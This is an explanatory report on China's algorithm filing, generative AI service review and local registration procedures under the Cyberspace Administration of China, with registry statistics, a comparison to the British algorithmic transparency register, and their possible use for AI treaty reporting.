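# China's algorithm registry and generative AI filings, and their possible use for treaty reporting

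## The regulator, the rules and the three procedures

China requires companies to report certain algorithms and AI services to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, if they offer them to the public. In this procedure, called filing (*beian*, 备案), a company puts the required information on record and receives a number. The requirement took effect for recommendation algorithms, such as those that order a news feed, in March 2022 and for generative AI services in August 2023. By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services, and another 955 applications had gone through a lighter procedure called local registration (*dengji*, 登记). These figures come from the CAC notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, published on 20 November 2026.

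China already requires many of its AI companies to report to a domestic regulator. This is relevant to a possible treaty because, if states ever agreed to limit or monitor the development of powerful AI, each would probably have to tell the others something about what its companies build. In treaty practice, a declaration is a statement of relevant activities and facilities that a state must make under a treaty, and that other states may then check. A national authority is the domestic body that collects this information and deals with the treaty's international organisation.

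### The CAC and its provincial offices

The CAC has a national office and an office in each province. The State Council, China's cabinet, gave it power over online content in a notice that the CAC cites as a legal basis in its 2018 rules for microblogs, *微博客信息服务管理规定*. Those rules also show how the agency normally divides its work, with the national office supervising the field nationwide and local offices supervising it in their own territory. The CAC is also an office of the Communist Party, and its website carries both names.

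A company with a generative AI service deals mostly with its provincial office, where it gets the filing form and submits its documents and test accounts. Provincial staff check the documents and test the model before passing the case to the national office, which reviews it again and issues the number. The *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies from Guangzhou's Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, describes this sequence. But *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk article by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, reports contradictory accounts from interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. In some accounts the provincial offices ran their own tests, and in others they only forwarded the documents, possibly because practice varies by province.

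Some of these offices handle many cases. Beijing's office had counted 257 filed services in the city by 15 July 2026, according to its notice *北京市新增1款已完成备案的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). That is more than a fifth of the national total. The office also has its own weekday telephone line for enquiries and applications.

The filing rules rank below national laws and the State Council's administrative regulations, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), but they still bind companies within their field. Their low rank makes them faster to adopt because they don't need a vote in the legislature. The CAC adopts a text at an office meeting, other ministries agree to it, and the agency heads sign the order.

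Chinese lawyers still disagree about what kind of legal act a filing is. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, argues that this dispute has hindered the algorithm filing and that the limits on what a filing must contain are unclear. Liu would class filing as a factual act, meaning roughly that the agency takes note of something without granting or refusing a right. That description fits the algorithm filing much better than the review of generative AI, where officials can keep a product off the market.

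### How the duty to file grew

The duty to file algorithms began as a policy proposal in the 2021 *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Comprehensive Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms*, which did not bind companies. The opinions show that the state wanted filings partly to detect unlawful uses of algorithms, since, in Pi and colleagues' translation, they tell officials to "severely punish" those that come to light through filing.

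The CAC's recommendation algorithm provisions, *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), imposed the first binding duty and have been in force since 1 March 2022. The draft named the CAC as the only responsible agency, but the final version added other authorities, as Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022) note alongside their English text in *Translation*. The ministries for industry and for public security signed the order, as did the market regulator.

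The name "recommendation" is slightly misleading. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), an overview by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, lists five families of algorithm under the provisions: those that generate or synthesise content, personalise it, rank it, search and filter it, or make scheduling decisions. Software that generates text or images therefore fell within the rules months before ChatGPT came out. Article 24 requires a provider to file online within ten working days of starting the service and include a self-assessment report. Article 27 adds a security assessment (*anquan pinggu*, 安全评估); *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security".

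The deep synthesis provisions followed in January 2023 and cover services that generate text, speech, music, images or virtual people. They added a new kind of filer, the technical supporter, which is a company that supplies the technology behind a service. Under Article 19, both the technical supporter and the user-facing provider must file. One company can be both. Bit Wise gives the example of Baidu's ERNIE model, which has one filing as a service provider for the consumer app and website and another as technical support for products sold to businesses. The CAC publishes deep synthesis filings in separate batches, and the seventh, in August 2024, contained 487 algorithms, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List* (2024).

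Seven agencies signed the CAC's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), the interim measures for generative AI services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. On paper, the measures add almost nothing to the duty to file. Article 17 requires a provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm under the 2022 provisions, which the deep synthesis provisions already required of most such providers.

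The CAC changed its practice by setting up a second procedure, the generative AI service filing, in which officials test the model before the public may use it. Pi and colleagues note that the rounds of consultation and testing with local offices have no explicit legal basis. A lawyer whom Bit Wise interviewed said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

The interim measures are very unlikely to have been replaced as of November 2026. The CAC still cited them as the basis for its filing work when it published its figures on 20 November, as did the Beijing office a day earlier in its *北京市生成式人工智能服务已登记信息公告（2026年11月19日）* (2026). Both used the measures' 2023 title, so a light amendment that kept the title is harder to rule out.

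Regulators have also issued separate interim measures for human-like interactive AI services, which took effect in July 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). Of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October, one was a human-like interactive service and three run on mobile phones.

China also has no general AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) confirmed on 4 November, a day after Wang Ruomeng, an official at the national planning commission, said that the government would speed up comprehensive AI legislation. The commission had already promised in July to speed up the law, in a briefing that ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) covered. Official statements have become firmer over the year, since in the spring the justice minister had spoken only of faster research into such legislation. A general law could give the pre-launch review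 the explicit legal basis it lacks, but it could also rewrite the procedure entirely.

### Who has to file

Under all the binding rules, a provider must file if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". This report calls this condition the public-opinion test. The phrase predates the filing system and comes from rules the CAC issued in November 2018, which required online platforms to assess their own security when they launched new services or expanded existing ones (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2018).

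USITO's *CAC Releases Regulation on Security Assessment of Internet Information Services* (2018) lists in English the services named in the 2018 rules, including forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, video clips, webcasts and mini-apps. A catch-all clause in the rules also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for its opinions or that can move people to take part in a particular activity.

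In practice, a service now meets the test roughly if the public can use it, though the treatment of business-only products is uncertain. Regulators count chatbots, even though a chatbot answers one person at a time and is neither much like a forum nor an obvious tool for mobilising a crowd. According to Pi and colleagues, the duty in practice covers every AI service open to the public, including chatbots, image generators and programming interfaces (APIs) that users can reach, even where a foreign company developed the model. The lawyers Wang and Yang, in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)*, advise clients to assume that any information service for the public may meet the test. Bit Wise heard from people in the industry that officials sometimes go further and include products meant only for business customers.

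Article 2 of the interim measures contains an important exemption. The measures do not apply to companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering a generative AI service to the mainland public. The regulators added this exemption after public comment on their April 2023 draft. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023) wrote in *平衡与发展* that it helped developers, who no longer had to worry about compliance while a model was still in research, and firms that wanted generative AI only for their own staff.

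The duty to file arises when a company opens a service to the public, not when it trains a model, which is a large gap for a treaty about powerful models. The duty does not depend on the model's size either. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, the official question-and-answer sheet on the measures, defines generative AI technology as models and related technology that can produce text, images, audio, video and so on. As the text reads, a company could train the largest model in the country and use it only for its own research, or sell it only abroad, without having to make a generative AI filing with the CAC. Some models very likely fall into this gap. The Chinese technology outlet 36Kr estimated in May 2024 that China had 305 models, about 45% of them successfully filed. Academic research institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and Bit Wise suggests that those institutions may never have meant to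 put them online.

The exemption appears only in the interim measures, so a company that sells generative AI only to businesses may avoid the pre-launch review but still have to file its algorithm as a technical supporter under the deep synthesis provisions.

### Three procedures and two lists

That leaves three procedures, which overlap in who must use them and differ in nearly everything else.

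| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI service filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must use it | Providers of recommendation, deep synthesis or generative AI services that meet the public-opinion test, and technical supporters of deep synthesis | Providers of generative AI services to the mainland public that meet the test | Providers of public applications or features that meet the test and call a model already on file |
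| Before or after launch | Within ten working days after the service starts | Before | Before |
| Who decides | The national CAC, through its online system | The provincial office first, then the national CAC | The local CAC office |
| What the authorities publish | Name and type of algorithm, company, product, main purpose and filing number | The service and its filing number, in a list that the CAC updates | The application and its "online number" |

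Local registration is lighter because officials have already examined the filed model that the application calls through an API, so the application's provider does not have to submit a security assessment report. The sources conflict on who makes the final decision. The CAC's notice leaves registration to local offices, while the Guangzhou bureau describes a single route for filing and registration that ends at the national CAC. The CAC's account is probably the better guide to current practice, since the agency runs the system and its notice dates from November 2026. An application that is already online must show users the name of the model it uses and the filing or online number.

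Press accounts often merge the algorithm registry, which is the published record of algorithm filings, with the CAC's list of generative AI services. English usage makes this easy, because writers call all three procedures "registration". Even careful scholars group them. Pi and colleagues use the single word *Beian* for the whole system and describe it as approval before market entry. That is a fair description of the generative AI review, but Article 24 lets a provider file an algorithm after launch. (The line has blurred somewhat in practice: the same authors report that some app stores now want an algorithm filing number before they list a new app.)

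The two lists also count different things. Pi and colleagues found 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations in the algorithm registry as of November 2025. About 87% of the entries concerned generative AI, either as a service or as technical support. The total is still not a count of approved AI models, because the registry also includes feeds, search tools and ranking systems, and a single model can appear in it twice, as ERNIE does. The 1,245 generative AI services are on a separate list with a separate review, and many of the same products should appear on both lists. The 955 local registrations add no models, since each application runs on a model that another filing already covers.

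## How an algorithm is filed online

A company files an algorithm on a website that the CAC runs. The company opens an account, describes itself, its algorithm and its product, and uploads a few documents. If the CAC accepts them, the company receives a filing number.

On 9 November 2026 the CAC switched off its old algorithm filing system and opened a single portal for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings, as it announced in *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The studies that describe the form in detail predate the switch. The legal rules on what a company must file are still those of 2022, so the new form probably keeps the main parts of the old one, but individual fields may well have changed.

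### The company account

The Guangzhou guide divides the procedure into an entity filing, in which officials review the company, and an algorithm filing. A company can't start the algorithm filing until it has passed the entity filing.

For the entity filing, the company submits its business licence, its legal representative's identity document and the record or licence that websites and apps need in mainland China. It also names an employee as responsible for the algorithm and submits that person's identity document and proof of employment, according to Pi and colleagues.

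The Guangzhou guide lists four main documents for the whole procedure. Two are mostly about the company: a letter of commitment and a description of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security. The other two are a self-assessment report and the text that the company proposes to publish. Liu writes that a company must set up a dedicated body for algorithm security, with management rules and an incident response plan. Even a start-up with one product therefore needs some internal organisation, at least on paper, before it can file.

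### What the company enters about the algorithm and the product

Article 24 of the recommendation provisions names only a few items, including the form of the service, its field of application and the type of algorithm. The online form covers more. Much of what outsiders know about it comes from a user manual that the CAC published in February 2022 and from two articles that examined the manual that year. Pekingnology's newsletter article *What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants* goes through the form field by field. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace commentary by Sheehan and Du (2022), concentrates on the manual's screenshots.

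The company first enters the algorithm's type, name, version number, launch date and field of use. On a second page, for "detailed" attributes, it describes the algorithm in up to 200 characters and picks an application scenario from a menu. It answers yes or no on whether the input includes biometric data and whether it includes identity information, which Sheehan and Du describe more broadly as other personal information. On the same page, the company can name and describe each open-source training dataset and each one it built itself. According to Sheehan and Du, it must also give the specific source of the data.

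The two articles disagree about whether a company has to fill in the training data fields. Sheehan and Du call the list of datasets a requirement, while Pekingnology reports that the whole part was optional. Pekingnology is probably right about the 2022 form, since it checks each field and Sheehan and Du don't mention the point. But that manual came out before the deep synthesis rules, when recommendation algorithms were the main concern. Pi and colleagues, who also worked from the CAC's templates for the self-assessment report, list data sources and model architecture among the detailed attributes, and they found that reports on generative AI must cover data security. A company that files a chatbot today very likely has to write something about its training data, but it is much less clear whether it must name every dataset.

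The form also has the headings "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but the manual has no pictures of those pages. Pekingnology guessed at the meaning of "strategy" from Article 12 of the provisions, which encourages companies to lower the weight of some content and break up runs of similar items. If so, the heading covers the rules a platform applies on top of its model's raw predictions.

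The third block covers the product. The company gives the product's name and type of users, and states whether users must register under their real names and whether the product needed earlier government approval. For each function that relies on the algorithm, the company explains how users reach it and describes it in fewer than 500 characters. Pi and colleagues also list monthly active users, controls over personalisation and measures to protect young people. Pekingnology places monthly active users in the company's block instead, so the field may have moved. The number of monthly active users is the only measure of scale among the known fields, and it covers the audience, not the model or the computing power behind the product.

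A technical supporter, which has no consumer product of its own to describe, explains how it supplies its technology instead.

### The self-assessment report

The self-assessment report is the longest part of a filing and the part outsiders know least about. The company uploads it as a PDF of up to 20 megabytes. In 2022, Sheehan and Du could only guess at its contents and thought it might be anything from cursory to comprehensive. Pi and colleagues have since analysed the CAC's templates for the report, but completed reports remain private.

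There are seven templates for the five legal families of algorithm, because the CAC splits two of the families. Search and filtering have separate templates, and so do the two roles in generative AI. The seven categories are:

- personalised recommendation
- information retrieval
- content filtering
- ranking and selection
- scheduling and decision-making, such as the dispatch of delivery drivers
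- generative AI, for a technical supporter
- generative AI, for a service provider

Every template has sections on reducing risk and on users' rights, but the other sections vary by type of algorithm. Companies that recommend, retrieve or rank content must explain how they keep it diverse. Only companies with scheduling algorithms must evaluate the algorithm's decisions. The templates for scheduling and for both kinds of generative AI cover model security, and only those for generative AI cover data security.

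The two generative AI templates differ according to who deals with the public. If a company licenses a voice model to a navigation app, the company is the technical supporter and the app's operator is the service provider. Both must describe the security of the model and the data, but only the service provider must explain how it governs content, meaning roughly what it does to keep unlawful or harmful material away from users. Since both must file, several companies can submit reports on the same underlying model.

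Scholars disagree about how well the templates fit their subjects. Pi and colleagues think they show a sophisticated understanding of how algorithms differ, while Liu complains that the required content is generic and ignores how risky an algorithm is. Both have a point, because the templates vary by type of algorithm but not by level of risk. A ranking algorithm on a small hobby forum gets the same template as one that decides what hundreds of millions of people read, and a service provider with a small image generator gets the same one as a company with a frontier language model. This is a serious weakness for a treaty about the most powerful models, because the parties would most want to know how large and capable a model is.

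The reports also differ from model cards, the short documents many AI developers publish on what a model is for and how well it performs. Sheehan and Du note that model cards emphasise performance, often across demographic groups, whereas the Chinese filings emphasise security as the government defines it.

### Whether companies hand over code or weights

Sheehan and Du concluded from the manual and further reporting that the Chinese government did not appear to have gained direct access to companies' algorithms or source code. Some observers had inferred that it had when the first filings appeared in August 2022.

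Pekingnology found two file uploads in the algorithm block, one for the self-assessment report and one for the proposed public text, each limited to 20 megabytes. A language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would not fit, because 20 megabytes holds about ten million numbers at two bytes each and even a small language model has hundreds of millions. Source code could fit, but neither the manual nor the longer list of materials in Pi and colleagues includes it. The company instead describes its model's architecture and logic in words.

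The CAC might ask for code on the two pages that the manual didn't show, or on the new portal. Still, it would be surprising if it had asked thousands of companies for their code and no one had mentioned it. In a separate, stricter review of generative AI services, officials get test accounts that let them see how a model behaves.

### The check, the number and the public notice

Under Article 25, officials must accept and publish a filing if its documents are complete, and tell the company if anything is missing. Liu describes this as a review of form, not substance, and Pi and colleagues likewise call it a procedural check through the online system.

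A filing number therefore means much less than press reports sometimes suggest. Feng's 2024 *South China Morning Post* article on one batch of entries was headlined *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*. If Liu is right, the CAC had only accepted 487 complete sets of documents. Liu wants officials to examine algorithms strictly before launch and approve or reject them, which is hard to reconcile with Liu's own view that a filing neither grants nor refuses a right.

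It is also unclear how much officials could check if they tried. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which employees of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language" to explain their technology to the CAC. The meeting took place in 2022 or earlier, and the agency has since handled thousands of filings. But in 2026, Pi and colleagues still considered it uncertain whether the authorities could fully verify such detailed submissions.

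Once the company has its number, Article 26 requires it to display the number prominently on its website or app, with a link to the public notice. It must also keep the filing up to date. The public sees only a small part of what the company submitted:

| Part of the filing | What the company gives the CAC | What the CAC publishes in its lists |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Business licence, identity documents, responsible employee, letter of commitment, account of internal security arrangements | Company name |
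| Algorithm | Type, name, version, launch date, data sources, use of biometric and personal data, model architecture and logic, risks, self-assessment report | Algorithm name, category and main purpose |
| Product | Name, functions and how users reach them, kind of users, monthly active users, protection of young people | Product name |
| Number | None, since the CAC issues it | Filing number |

Apart from these six items, the company writes a short public text about the algorithm. According to the Guangzhou guide, the text covers the algorithm's basic principle, its operating mechanism, its purpose and the setting in which the company uses it. Liu points out that the rules don't specify which details the text must include, so companies largely decide how much to reveal.

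Most reveal very little. Weibo, a social media platform similar to X, filed the algorithm behind its "hot search" list, which ranks the topics that people are searching for and has a large influence on what China talks about. Its public entry amounts to one formula:

hot search score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

Weibo doesn't define any of these terms. Readers can't calculate a score because they don't know how the platform measures popularity, over what period, or how large the coefficient is. Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about this algorithm could more or less have guessed the description.

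Other companies wrote more. According to the entry for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, the algorithm uses information about a person's device, location and behaviour to estimate how likely they are to interact with a video. The company says it also mixes in categories the user has rarely watched, along with some random content, so that people don't see only what they already like. The entry, which Pekingnology translated in full, is a reasonable introduction to how a recommendation feed works. But it contains no figures, such as the share of random videos, and outsiders couldn't use it to check whether Douyin works as described.

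### What outsiders can learn from the registry

Each entry contains little information, but several thousand of them together are useful. Pi and colleagues have made the most thorough attempt to use them. They read 17 Chinese official documents, including the user manual and the seven templates, and compared them with their British counterparts on aims, legal basis, scope, required information and disclosure. They then analysed the published entries. The CAC releases these in batches of Word documents, which researchers have to download and combine before counting anything.

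By November 2025, 76% of the organisations in the registry had filed only one algorithm. The most frequent filers were Tencent with 33 entries, ByteDance with 23, Baidu with 19, the computer vision company SenseTime with 16 and the chatbot company Xiaobing with 14. These five account for less than 2% of the 5,822 entries. Generative AI service providers account for 67.3% of the entries, and technical supporters of generative AI account for another 20%.

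Most of the generative AI entries are recent. The first list, in August 2022, had 30 algorithms. By April 2024, five batches of deep synthesis filings totaled 940, according to Liu. The percentages in Pi and colleagues imply roughly 5,100 generative AI entries by November 2025, more than five times the April 2024 total.

The November 2025 count is now a year old, and the CAC has almost certainly added to the registry since. Digital Policy Alert's *Published Fifth CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*, part of a database that tracks digital regulation, records the eleventh to fourteenth batches in May, July, September and November 2025. The CAC issued another notice on 7 January 2026, probably for the fifteenth batch, given the two-month interval between the earlier ones.

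Individual entries should now be easier to look up. Pi and colleagues complained that the CAC offered no proper search page, though Liu had written in 2025 that the public could look up filings on the old portal. Both accounts can be true if the old portal displayed entries but had no good way to search or filter them. Visitors to the new portal can search by company, filing name or number, according to ITHome's *网信办：互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线* (2026). That helps a customer who wants to check a particular app, but a researcher who wants to count every filing by small companies in one industry may still need the Word documents.

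An outsider can learn from the entries which companies are active, in what line of business, and roughly since when. The entries distinguish companies that serve the public from those that supply technology to others, and they show which foreign firms take part. The batch Feng described, for example, included the American computer maker HP. An entry may also reveal a company's plans before its product becomes well known.

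The number of entries can be misleading, however, because several local governments pay companies for successful filings. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to one million yuan per algorithm, so some companies presumably file products that hardly anyone uses. Outsiders can't correct for this because the CAC doesn't publish the user numbers it collects.

Outsiders also cannot see a model's training data, architecture, security report or anything about its capabilities. A student team's image filter and a model that cost a hundred million dollars to train could be filed in the same category, with entries that look much alike apart from the companies' names.

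The registry's most useful feature for a treaty may be that the CAC can easily add to it. Sheehan and Du argued in 2022 that even a skeletal registry would show officials what information they lacked and give them a structure for demanding more. This has largely happened. The CAC extended the system to deep synthesis and generative AI, and in 2025 it also built in the new rules on labelling AI-generated content, as Pi and colleagues describe. Adding a few fields to a form that thousands of companies already fill in would be a smaller change, at least technically.

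### The British register

In the United Kingdom, by contrast, government bodies file records of the algorithmic tools they use, and private companies don't file at all. The records follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which central government departments have had to use since February 2024. The register had only about eighty records by 2025, far fewer than China's, but each is far more informative than a Chinese entry. Departments publish the model's architecture and performance, the data behind it, the role of human reviewers and any impact assessment on a website that anyone can search.

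No official has to approve a British record, and a department that fails to publish one can still use its tool. Pi and colleagues describe a tool that the Hampshire and Thames Valley police forces meant to use to grade the risk of domestic abuse. The published record lists 46 risk factors and includes a promise of an impact assessment before deployment. By 2025 the assessment had not appeared. The project was on hold, but the record didn't mention this, and the researchers knew it only from other sources. In 2022 a House of Lords committee had argued that, to stay reliable, such a register would need regular reviews and some penalty for missing or incomplete entries.

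## How a generative AI service is reviewed before launch

The interim measures do not describe the review that a generative AI service must pass before launch. Much of what outsiders know comes from lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed in spring 2024, who said the procedure was poorly formalised and constantly changing. The Guangzhou guide, from about early 2025, and the study that Pi and colleagues published in June 2026 both support the outline.

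### From the first contact to the number

According to the Guangzhou guide, the review has six steps:

1. The company contacts its provincial CAC office and gets the filing form.
2. It prepares its documents, following the form and the points that officials will assess.
3. It tests the model itself, writes up the results and sets up accounts for the officials.
4. It submits the documents and the accounts to the provincial office.
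5. The provincial office checks the documents and runs a technical test for security. If the service fails, the company changes its documents or its model as the office asks and submits again. If it passes, the office sends the case to the national CAC.
6. The national CAC checks the documents again and carries out its own technical review. If the service passes, the company gets a number. If it fails, the company has to go through the filing again.

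Failing at the last step is therefore expensive, and a company has good reason to hope that its provincial office finds the problems first.

Companies usually complete the online algorithm filing before the review begins. In 2024, lawyers disagreed about who initiated the review. Some said the company applied for it, while others said the CAC asked for it after seeing the algorithm filing. Under the Guangzhou guide, the company makes the first contact, so this was probably the settled practice by 2025, at least in Guangdong.

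Part of the confusion dates from 2023, when the April draft of the interim measures relied on the 2018 security assessment for online platforms, in which the police also have a role. That summer, some lawyers called the new procedure "security assessment 2.0". By the time of Bit Wise's interviews, the name was no longer in use and only the CAC enforced the procedure.

### What the company hands over

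Bit Wise lists five attachments to the filing form, and all five are also in the Guangzhou guide:

- a security self-assessment report, in which the company gives the results of its own tests
- the service agreement that users accept
- the annotation rules, which are the company's instructions to the people who label its training data
- a list of keywords that the service blocks
- the set of questions that the company uses to test the model

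The guide adds a privacy policy to the required documents. The company must also supply information about the service's functions, how the algorithm works, the training data and how it moderates content.

Officials can learn more from these papers than from an algorithm filing, because some of them are working documents. The annotation rules are a good example. An annotator may have to mark which of two draft answers is better, and training then pushes the model towards answers of that kind. An official who reads the rules can see what the company rewards before asking the model a single question. (A company could of course write one set of rules for the CAC and use another.)

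Since November 2025, companies have prepared these papers under a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which sets numerical pass marks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has published a translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The standard is formally separate from the filing rules, but Pi and colleagues call it a de facto benchmark for the review.

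### Who tests the model, and how

The company has to provide two kinds of test account, one with its extra moderation, such as keyword filters, and one without. The Guangzhou guide gives no reason for this, but the two accounts probably let testers tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from the added moderation. If the moderated account refuses a question on a forbidden subject and the other account answers it, the moderation caused the refusal.

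The unmoderated account probably gives the Chinese state its closest look at a model under any of the three procedures. The company also supplies details of its API, which could let testers send large numbers of questions automatically. Neither list of materials includes the model's weights or source code, so officials learn about the model from its answers, much as a customer would.

It is much less clear who runs the tests. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced them to other organisations, but the article doesn't name those organisations. The Guangzhou guide makes Guangdong's provincial office responsible for the first technical test, but the office could still pay a contractor to run it. Outsiders therefore can't judge how skilled the testers are.

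Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that the tests put content security first, meaning roughly that the model must not produce material forbidden on political or other grounds. The interim measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". The article mentions no test of dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Officials may still have run such tests, but the omission suggests that these were not what delayed companies in 2024.

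When a model does badly in testing, the company fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) and officials test it again. The process can take several rounds, and the 2026 study by Pi and colleagues suggests that it still does.

### How long it takes

Nobody outside the system can give a reliable figure for how long the review takes. Article 25 of the 2022 provisions gives officials thirty working days to handle an algorithm filing once the documents are complete. The interim measures set no such limit for the tests of a generative AI service, and the Guangzhou guide doesn't mention one. Bit Wise reports that some companies might spend a long time revising and resubmitting.

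The delay may affect which products companies build. Bit Wise suggests that some will focus on business customers, where the hurdle is lower, or launch abroad while they wait.

One lawyer said in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was thinking of requiring the full review only for riskier models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process for large models and cut companies' costs. Two years later, neither the agency's notices nor the study by Pi and colleagues mentions a category of low-risk models that may skip the tests. However, the CAC now completes far more filings, so the process must have become faster or better staffed.

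### Registration or licence

Scholars disagree about whether this review process amounts to registration or licensing. The distinction matters for a treaty because a regulator that can keep a product off the market has far more leverage to demand more information than one that only records what companies send.

Bit Wise sets out two opposing views of whether the review amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar who studies Chinese technology regulation, cites lawyers who observed that many AI firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and needed no licence before launch. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the Carnegie commentary on the 2022 form, concluded that regulators treated the process as "more like a licensing regime than a simple registration process", withholding their acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe and secure.

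The law supports Zhang's reading. Article 17 of the interim measures requires an assessment and a filing, while Article 23 requires a provider to get an administrative licence if a law or administrative regulation demands one, so the drafters evidently distinguished filings from licences. They could hardly have made Article 17 a licensing requirement anyway, because China's Administrative Licensing Law doesn't allow ministries to create licences through their own rules, and the interim measures are ministry rules.

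Nearly everything known about how the review works in practice supports Sheehan's view. Officials test the model before launch and can send it back. The Guangzhou guide provides for failure at both levels, which a system that only kept records would not need. Pi and colleagues, writing two years after Bit Wise's interviews, note that a company without a filing may be unable to launch or may have to take its service down.

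On this evidence, Sheehan is right that the full review is effectively a licence, though it is not called one. Zhang's description fits local registration much better, which has grown quickly since they both wrote.

In one respect the review may be harder on companies than a real licensing process. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, an authority that refuses a licence must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to appeal. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail the filing review, because it adjusts its model and tries again. This means officials can ask for further changes without ever issuing a refusal that the company could challenge.

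The CAC publishes lists of the services that pass review but not of those it refuses, so outsiders can't calculate a pass rate or find out which companies gave up. They also can't tell whether a well-known model is missing from the lists because it failed, because it is still in testing, or because its developer never applied.

### Local registration

A travel company that adds a chatbot to its app can use the lighter procedure, local registration, if the chatbot runs on another company's filed model. The company doesn't have to submit the security assessment report, which is probably the most laborious document. According to the Guangzhou guide, it still submits the other materials, including the keyword list, test questions and test accounts. Pi and colleagues, however, describe registration as mainly record-keeping, without prior approval of substance. Local offices may collect the test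 accounts but use them less than in a full filing, though the sources don't make clear how closely officials check these materials.

The rule covers applications that call a filed model "directly". A company that fine-tunes a filed model before offering it to the public arguably has a different model, and on a strict reading it would need its own full filing. An application built on a foreign model that nobody has filed in China can't use this route.

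The CAC wants companies to display the underlying model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. If companies comply, a user of a small app can find out whose model it uses, and a researcher could count how many products depend on each of the large developers, which the CAC's own figures don't show.

### How fast the lists have grown

| Date | Services filed, total | Local registrations, total |
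|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 64 | none |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 30 June 2025 | 439 | 233 |
| 1 November 2025 | 611 | 306 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 28 February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The figure for the end of 2023 comes from a CAC report summarised in China Daily (Cui, 2025, *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*). MLex, a regulatory news service that has followed the CAC's totals since then, reported that companies completed 238 new filings in 2024 (*China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024*, 2025) and 446 in 2025 (*China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). Companies completed another 497 in the first ten months of 2026. The rows for February and June 2026 are calculated from the preceding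 or following total and the number of new entries.

Many of the companies that file are not AI developers in the usual sense. The delivery company Shunfeng and the phone and car maker Xiaomi, for example, each completed a filing in spring 2025, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025).

The national standard took effect on 1 November 2025, the same date as the total in GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025). Companies completed 137 filings in the following two months, so the standard didn't stop the process. The number then fell to 48 in January and February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). The first services that had to meet the new standard may have needed more time. The long New Year holiday could also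 explain much of the drop, or companies and officials may have hurried to finish cases before the end of the year.

The number of new filings rose to 124 in July and August (第一财经, *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026) and to 133 in September and October, or about fifteen a week, compared with fewer than five a week in 2024. If the national CAC still carries out a technical review of every service, as the Guangzhou guide describes, much of that review is probably standardised by now, because officials could hardly study fifteen unfamiliar models a week in depth.

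Local registrations have grown faster still. In September and October 2026 they made up 63% of new entries on the two lists, so most newly listed products now run on a model that has already been through the full review.

Provincial offices announce new entries before the national CAC compiles them. In November 2026, Shanghai announced six filings and Guangdong three on the same day, and Beijing then announced 106 local registrations in one batch, according to the headlines listed beside 第一财经's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026). The national CAC had updated its list only twice by August 2024, but now issues figures about every two months.

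Two provincial offices, in Beijing and Shanghai, handle the first round of tests for a large share of China's generative AI services. Beijing had over 200 filed models in January 2026, 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). By mid-July, Beijing's 257 services and Shanghai's 171 together made up about two fifths of the total.

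### Phones and human-like services

In 2026 the CAC began to single out certain classes of service in its notices, starting with on-device services for phones, in which the model runs at least partly on the phone instead of on the company's servers. The agency announced seven of them on 15 July, in a notice that its Beijing office reposted (网信北京, *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告*, 2026). According to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026), the CAC had never before cleared models made specifically for smartphones.

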